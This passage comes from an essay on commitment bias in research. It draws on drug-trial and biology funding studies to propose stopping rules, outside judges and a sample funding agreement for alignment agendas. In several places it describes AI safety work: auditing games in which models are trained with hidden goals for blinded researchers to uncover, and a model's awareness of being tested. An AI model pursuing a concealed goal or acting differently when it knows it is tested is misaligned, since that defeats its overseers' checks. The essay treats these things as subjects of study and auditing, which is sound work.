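A firm can reasonably bet on a drug that is less likely to succeed if it would earn more. Guedj and Scharfstein checked whether early-stage firms were aiming at larger markets or trying more original drugs, and found that allowing for both made almost no difference. The drugs that early-stage firms brought to market averaged $12.7 million in first-year sales, against $99.7 million for those of established firms. But there were only seven such drugs from early-stage firms, and an established firm can sell more of the same drug because it already has a sales force.

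Inexperience is a more serious alternative explanation. Other economists had earlier found a similar pattern, with small firms slightly more likely to enter Phase II and less likely to advance from it, and had concluded that firms get better at running trials with practice. Inexperience could explain why early-stage firms did worse in Phase II. It doesn't easily explain why the ones with more cash did worst, unless investors had given the most money to the firms with the weakest drugs. That is possible, since Guedj and Scharfstein themselves suggest that some firms may have had more cash because they raised it when stock market investors were excited about biotechnology.

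The figures also suggest that leniency wasn't the full explanation. If early-stage firms had started with equally good drugs and had simply been slower to drop the bad ones, at least as large a share of all their drugs should have reached Phase III. But only 8% of their Phase I drugs advanced to Phase II and then to Phase III within the time limits, compared with 16% of the established firms' drugs. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 9% of the time, but regulators also approved a larger share of all the established firms' drugs (15%) than of all the early-stage firms' drugs (6%). So early-stage firms probably had weaker drugs, less skill or too little money for Phase III.

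Weaker drugs would explain some of the Phase II failures even without bias, but a firm with weaker drugs should have moved fewer of them into Phase II, and these firms moved more. They may not have known that their drugs were weaker, since Phase I gives little evidence of whether a drug works, and its results didn't significantly predict which drugs went forward. If so, the managers had very little evidence to hold them back when they made the decision.

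*A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analysed more than 3,000 drug projects, stresses that firms also choose drugs for commercial reasons. An established firm may drop a promising drug because the market is too small to interest it. Some of the gap in the first row of decisions may therefore come from large firms giving up on sound ideas. The most striking figure, the 3%, also rests on a single drug, so one more would have doubled it.

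Outside partners didn't seem to help early-stage firms drop poor candidates. Almost two-thirds of these firms' drugs had an alliance when Phase I began, typically with a large company that helped pay for the trials in return for the right to sell the drug. The drugs with alliances went forward at about the same rate as those without. A sophisticated funder may therefore not stop an alignment team from continuing too long.

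Of the 59 drugs that early-stage firms took into Phase II within two years, 51 had not entered Phase III three years later. The price of Phase III must have stopped some of them, but others presumably stopped because a count of shrinking tumours showed that the drug didn't work. If so, commitment delayed that finding by only one trial, which took perhaps two years and cost perhaps $24 million. An alignment team has no comparable measure of success, and no regulator will review its results at the end. The same leniency could last much longer in alignment research, because each disappointing result is about as ambiguous as a Phase I trial.

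### Long-term funding for biologists

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and told him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later he had good evidence that it worked, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

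Capecchi was more committed than his reviewers and also right. People rarely tell stories about the scientists who ignored the same advice and wasted four years, so one success can't show that commitment usually leads to success. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) looked for systematic evidence by comparing scientists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, usually appoints its investigators for five years and renews most of them. It selects people, not projects, and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and an investigator who loses her appointment gets two more years of funding while she looks for another source. The NIH mostly funds specific projects and is less tolerant of failure.

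Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 investigators whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI chooses scientists who are already very successful, so the comparison group was 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH funding. Removing people in either group who had no plausible counterpart in the other left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

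They then used each scientist's record to estimate the probability q that HHMI would appoint her, and weighted each prize winner in proportion to q / (1 − q). A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They also compared how much each group's output had changed since before the appointments, so that a lasting difference in talent wouldn't count as an effect of the funding.

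By this method, HHMI funding raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% of papers in the life sciences by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 97%. The investigators also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, though this estimate is less certain. Their papers overlapped in topic with their own earlier work about 10% less than the prize winners' papers did, and a wider range of journals cited the investigators' work.

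The two groups' output was much the same for about three years, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who had judged the programme after two years would have seen no effect. Supporters of an alignment agenda make a similar argument when they ask for more time, saying that an early evaluation would miss its benefits.

The blog Nintil gives good reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. The weighting works only if HHMI chose people for qualities that Azoulay and colleagues could measure, and their statistical model accounted for only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed. HHMI's judges also examined each candidate's work and plans closely, so they may have recognised people who were about to do something important anyway. Before their appointments, the investigators already had an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize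 winners. A simpler, unweighted comparison of each scientist with her own past gives a rise in top papers of a little over 40%. Azoulay and colleagues preferred the weighted figure because the investigators had already been improving faster before HHMI chose them.

HHMI also gave its investigators more money, and they didn't publish more per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues don't claim that the scheme would work for less exceptional scientists, or that HHMI could expand it without lowering the quality of its reviews.

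For alignment, this is evidence for patience and secure funding, but not for sticking to one idea. HHMI committed to individual researchers and let them abandon whatever wasn't working, and they changed direction more than the prize winners did. An organisation that exists to pursue one agenda gives its researchers money and time but not the freedom to leave the agenda. The study also relied on citations, which an exciting claim can attract before anyone knows whether it is true. In a field that can't agree on what counts as success, a team with a high b might do very well by that measure.

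### How large is b?

None of these studies measured b, the probability that a team whose attempt did not succeed still reports promise. The students in Staw's study allocated money, the drug firms decided whether to run another trial, and the biologists published papers. A team can continue a failing agenda and describe it honestly, or drop it and still call it a success.

It is easy to get a misleading number from the drug figures. If every firm had equally good drugs, and the established firms held back exactly the ones that deserved it, then the early-stage firms took forward about 10% of the undeserving drugs when they were short of cash and about 55% when they had plenty. But the approval rates cast doubt on the first assumption, and no one has shown the second. Even if both were true, these percentages would measure how often firms continued with undeserving drugs, not how often they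 reported that the drugs were promising. Still, the figures suggest that b isn't fixed by human nature, and that the same kind of organisation could be fairly candid or very biased depending on its circumstances.

Money alone doesn't determine how strongly commitment biases judgement. The early-stage firms with more cash made the worst judgements about their drugs, but the HHMI investigators, who were also well funded, moved on from old topics more than their peers. A likely reason is that an investigator who dropped an idea kept her funding, while a manager who dropped her only drug might lose the firm. Similarly, Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, found that making a negative outcome less threatening was among the most effective ways to make people more responsive to bad news.

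The NIH's Pioneer Award, which resembles HHMI's programme, funds selected scientists for up to five years. According to Nintil, six of 21 winners in one evaluation thought their project had failed. So scientists with secure and flexible funding will sometimes admit failure. But we can't calculate b from this without knowing how many of the other 15 projects had also failed.

An observer who doesn't know b can still reason about it. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.30 and thinks that a team with a power of 0.8 is equally likely to have a b of 0.05 or 0.5. In this model, she can find the correct credence after a promising report by putting her average estimate of b, 0.275, into the formula, which gives 0.57. If she instead worked out her credence for each value of b, 0.87 and 0.44, and averaged them, she would get about 0.66. That is too high because a promising report is more likely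 to come from a biased team, so hearing one should also make her more suspicious of the team.

These studies give an outsider no reason to assume that b is below 0.30 for an organisation with one agenda and no agreed measure of success. Above that level, the organisation's promising reports are worth less than a small, candid team's. But the replications of Staw's experiment are too mixed to suggest that people nearly always defend what they chose, so b probably isn't near 0.88, the level that would cancel the overall advantage of full commitment. The weak thesis therefore probably still holds, but much of what an outsider learns from a fully committed team will come from the failures it admits.

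## Committing fully and still accepting a negative result

A team commits its resources when it hires people and buys chips. It also commits its judgement if it decides for itself what counts as success and whether it has succeeded. The argument for full commitment requires a team to commit only its resources, so the team could in principle let others do some of the judging without losing anything.

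The model of biased reporting shows how much this could be worth. Suppose an attempt has a power of 0.8 and that safeguards cut b, the chance that an unsuccessful team still reports promise, from 0.5 to 0.1. The likelihood ratio of a promising report then rises from 1.8 to 8.2:

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 8.2

An observer who starts at 0.30 would end at 0.78 after a promising report instead of 0.44. She would also hear the team admit failure 68% of the time instead of 38%. Averaged over both kinds of report, her credence changes by

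average change = 0.42 × s × (1 − b)

where 0.42 is 2 × 0.30 × 0.70. The safeguards raise this average from 17 percentage points to 30. Extra resources couldn't do the same, because even a perfect attempt, with a power of 1, would move her by only 21 points if b stayed at 0.5.

Nobody has measured whether any safeguard cuts b by that much in alignment research. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on managers and from psychology journals.

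### Who should write the stopping rule?

A stopping rule is a condition under which a team will drop its agenda. The team has to write the rule down before it knows which rule would let the project continue.

Simonson and Staw compared several remedies for escalation. One of the three that worked best was setting minimum targets that would force a change of policy if people missed them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports less encouraging results from experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing product. Rules that the executives wrote for themselves at the launch did little good. A rule that somebody else had set beforehand was one of the two best remedies out of five, but it didn't remove the bias completely. The executives may have written lenient rules, or found it hard to write accurate ones for such a complicated decision. Some also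 ignored their own rules.

*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) describes a less obvious way for people to escape bad news. Its participants, mostly MBA students and some mid-level managers, considered a new valve for lorries. Two years after the launch, its market share was well below the forecast because of a production fault that nobody could fix. The participants had figures showing that the company could expect to earn much more by selling the equipment than by carrying on, but 68 of 130 people kept the product.

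Participants also divided 100 points among three factors according to how much each mattered to the product's success. Nothing they learned after the launch should have changed these weights. But when a factor turned out worse than they had expected, they tended to lower its weight by about two points for each step down in their rating of it. An alignment team could likewise give less weight to the measures that turn out badly, and a rule such as "stop if the results are poor overall" would allow this. A better rule lists the measures and the weight of each.

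### End dates

An agenda with an end date stops unless someone makes a case for extending it, rather than continuing until someone decides to stop it. A date is also hard to reinterpret, which is useful when a team can't yet say what failure would look like.

But people who are close to finishing want to finish. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention research on information technology projects in which managers replaced the goal of earning a return with that of completing the project. An alignment team might similarly spend its final year perfecting a tool that it no longer expects to improve safety.

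A funder may prefer to set several dates and decide at each whether to continue. *Are Really New Product Development-Projects Harder to Shut Down* reports an experiment in which managers received profit and market share targets at the start, then reviewed a product in stages as it fell further behind them. Managers were more reluctant to drop a highly original product than a slightly cheaper, smaller version of an existing one, even though the figures for both were identical. This suggests that funders may also be reluctant to drop alignment agendas, most of which are original.

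The way a funder describes the stages may matter. A real option is an investment that buys the right, but not the duty, to invest more later. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found that people who first saw a project described as a real option took later news about the decisive event as more negative and more important, and escalated their commitment less. The researchers even recommend keeping the same person in charge of such a project, since she has learned which event to watch for.

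Accepting a negative result requires an event that everyone will recognise as a failure. Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argued in 2004 that firms seldom abandon staged investments if they can redefine the goal. Suppose a team's lie detector fails at the second stage, and the team decides that the tool is really for discovering unexpected concepts. They may be right, and the new project may even be a good one, but if the funder lets the money carry over, no stage will ever end in failure. The team should have to apply for funding for the new goal as if it were a new agenda.

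### Judges who don't already believe

Bringing in a new decision maker worked best on the senior executives, slightly better than the predetermined rule. A new person has no past choice to defend, but she may have the same beliefs as the old one.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues separated the effect of having made a decision from the effect of believing in the product. Some participants made the launch decision and were told it could put them on the fast track to senior management. Others only gave anonymous opinions and then supposedly worked on something else for two years. The first group kept the failing product more often. But once the researchers controlled for how promising each person thought the product was after the bad news, having made the decision no longer had a statistically significant effect. People who had been optimistic at the start gave the bad news too little weight, whether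 or not they had chosen the product. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, similarly found that people who preferred a course of action but hadn't chosen it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it.

So someone who has believed in an agenda for ten years may be little better at judging it than its founder. Funders usually look for judges who know the subject, and most of those people already have an opinion. Even choosing a judge with no opinion may not be enough to prevent escalation. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision maker reduced escalation but didn't end it. Outside oversight also costs a lot and has side effects, according to *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*.

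Blinding helps when neutral experts are scarce. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, known as an auditing game, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind recommends this as a test of whether people understand a model's internals, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which sparse autoencoders have been useful. The searchers could be fully committed to their method because the researchers who trained the model already knew the answer. If the searchers named the wrong goal, they couldn't argue that it was right in some broader sense.

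An auditing game works only for questions that someone can answer beforehand, such as which goal researchers planted in a model. Nobody knows beforehand which goals a model picked up by itself.

### Something simple to beat

A strong, simple baseline makes a negative result harder to reinterpret, because a team can't call a moderate score promising when the baseline scores higher. For example, Google DeepMind's researchers point out that sparse autoencoders didn't beat the two-prompt pattern that Anthropic used to counter Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

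The team has to name the competing method before the results arrive, and someone else should tune it, since a researcher has little reason to improve a method she hopes to beat. The task also has to fit the team's goal. A probe can detect lies without explaining them, so a team that wants to understand a model should compete at predicting its behavior. Google DeepMind suggests asking researchers to find a small change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively, or to predict what will happen when they remove part of its internal activity. They could compete against someone who has read the model's answers but never looked inside it.

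When ambitious work has no simple method to beat, a public challenge can serve instead. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presented models that nobody had interpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, while Redwood's injury classifier had about 200,000 times as many. A team that can't explain one of the AlgZoo models can hardly blame a lack of computing power, although it can still argue that tiny networks are unusual. Such a challenge becomes a test only if someone sets a deadline and defines what counts as an explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes a suitable measure, which replaces a network's real activity with predicted activity.

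### Promising to publish before the results

Psychologists have tried to keep failures from going unpublished by using registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

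Suppose that both groups tested equally good hypotheses and that every ordinary study was published. Then 56 of every 100 ordinary studies should have had negative results, but only four reported one, so about 93% of the negative results were turned into positive ones, which gives a b of 0.93. The true figure is almost certainly lower, because many negative results probably went unpublished and researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues think that less selective publication, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the gap, but their comparison can't show how much of the gap the registered report format caused.

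An alignment funder could copy the format by approving the test in advance and paying for the write-up whatever the outcome. This wouldn't stop a team from writing a vague report. The format is also harder to use for companies and for groups such as MIRI that keep their methods private. They could let an outside judge see the work under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the judge's verdict and estimate of the attempt's power. Readers would then know how much weight to give a failure without knowing what the team had tried.

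### Who decides on renewal?

If the person who judges the test also decides whether the team members keep their jobs, she may soften the verdict to protect the team. A funder can avoid this by asking one person to judge only whether the team passed and another to decide on its funding, neither of whom should be on the team.

This helps more if a negative result doesn't ruin anyone. Biyalogorsky and colleagues quote a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak who counted a product team as a success when it rightly stopped early, and called one such project "the world's fastest failure". That fits Simonson and Staw's finding about less threatening outcomes. Their third effective remedy was to judge people by how they made a decision instead of how it turned out.

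The evidence for both is shaky. Other researchers later repeated the evaluation experiment twice, first as closely as they could and then with a stronger version and more participants, and found no effect either time. Barton and colleagues tested a related remedy in a working organisation and found that reducing the risk of project failure didn't reduce escalation. A laboratory still has good reason to guarantee its researchers a year's salary after a negative result, since it's hard to hire people for a three-year test if failing it will end their careers. But it shouldn't assume that the guarantee will make them candid.

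Separation also creates a risk that a distant funder will stop an agenda for reasons unrelated to the test. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team more than three years before the team's deadline. A written commitment should therefore bind both the people who provide the resources and those who use them.

### A written commitment

Suppose an invented team wants to show that interpretability can reveal a model's goals. Before it starts, the team and its funder might sign this:

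| Part | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Core claim | When training gives a language model a goal, people can find the mechanisms behind it and tell from them what the goal is. |
| Resources judged sufficient | Twelve researchers and 500 chips for three years, from January 2027. With these, the team puts its chance of success at 0.8 if the core claim is true. With half of them, it puts the chance at 0.3. |
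| Date | The test begins on 1 November 2029. Funding ends on 31 December. |
| Judge | An outside group trains 20 models, gives each a different secret goal, and marks the answers without knowing who wrote them. None of its members has worked on the agenda or publicly predicted the result. |
| Baseline to beat | A second group of auditors gets the same number of hours. It may question the models and use simple probes, but not the team's tools. |
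| Pass mark | The team names at least 15 of the 20 goals, and at least five more than the second group. |
| Publication | The judge publishes every answer and score within 60 days. |

They also agree what each result will mean:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The team passes | The core claim holds for planted goals in models of this kind. The team may apply for money to try larger ones. |
| The team names 15 or more, but the second group nearly matches it | People could find these goals without tracing mechanisms, so the test doesn't support the claim. The funder doesn't renew. |
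| The team names fewer than 15, with full resources | This is evidence against the core claim, at a power of 0.8. The team drops the agenda. |
| The team names fewer than 15, with half the resources | This is weak evidence, at a power of 0.3. The funder decides whether to pay for a proper attempt. |

Testing 20 models rather than five makes it easier to tell a strong method from a weak one. If we leave the second group aside, a team whose method finds 85% of such goals on average has a 93% chance of naming at least 15 out of 20, while a team whose method finds half of them has a 2% chance. With five models and a pass mark of four, the chances would be 84% and 19%, so a weak method would pass far too often.

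If an agenda with a false core claim passes 2% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 40 and raises an observer's probability that the claim is true from 0.30 to 0.94. A failure with full resources lowers it to 0.08, which is not quite low enough to meet the doctors' threshold, so this test is conclusive only if the team succeeds. The team would probably need more people or more time to make a failure conclusive too.

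A researcher who began with great confidence may still believe the core claim after the same failure. The agreement requires her to stop spending the funder's money on it, but she can keep her belief and say in public that she thinks the funder is making a mistake.

People worry about goals that emerge during ordinary training, but goals planted on purpose may leave clearer traces. No judge can close this gap in the agreement, so the first row of results mentions only planted goals.

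### What the safeguards may cost

Doubt might weaken the work, since people who have signed a page describing their own failure may put in less effort than people who never considered it, and the best of them may join a more confident team. In the model, the safeguards would stop being worthwhile for learning from the report if they reduced the attempt's power from 0.8 to below about 0.44, which would be a very large effect for a signed page. For someone with a prior of 0.30, that drop would also cut the chance of success from 24% to 13%, so a smaller loss could still matter to anyone who cares more about solving the problem than about testing an agenda. But the outside judge does most of the doubting, so the team can stay hopeful.

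Strict rules can also end agendas that would have succeeded slowly. Suppose a five-year agenda is reviewed after each of its first four years, and each review has a 60% chance of stopping a doomed agenda and a 15% chance of stopping a sound one. On average, the reviews save more than three of the five years on a doomed agenda. But they also end 48% of sound agendas early, which lowers the power of the attempt from 0.8 to about 0.42. Even with b at 0.1, the observer learns slightly less than she would have from the original biased team left alone. A single review lowers the power only to 0.68, and she still learns much more than she would have from that team. So a funder who expects slow progress should review rarely, and accept that a bad agenda will sometimes run for years longer than it should.

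A harder objection to answer is that researchers often can't say early on what would count as failure. A team still working out what to measure would have to invent a pass mark, and might then spend years pursuing a meaningless number. One reply is that such a team isn't ready for full commitment, and should use a small budget and a short deadline to find out what a fair test would be. This works if a few months is enough, but some agendas may need years of concentrated work before anybody can say what success looks like.

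I think this objection survives, because the best-supported kind of stopping rule comes from outside the team.

In the experiments with senior executives, the right decision was so clear that all 20 academic experts who saw the figures chose to stop. The experimenters could therefore supply a sound rule. By contrast, nobody outside MIRI could have said in 2017 what three years of work on a new foundation for AI should produce. MIRI's donors could have set an end date and appointed a judge, but they could not have told the judge what would count as success.
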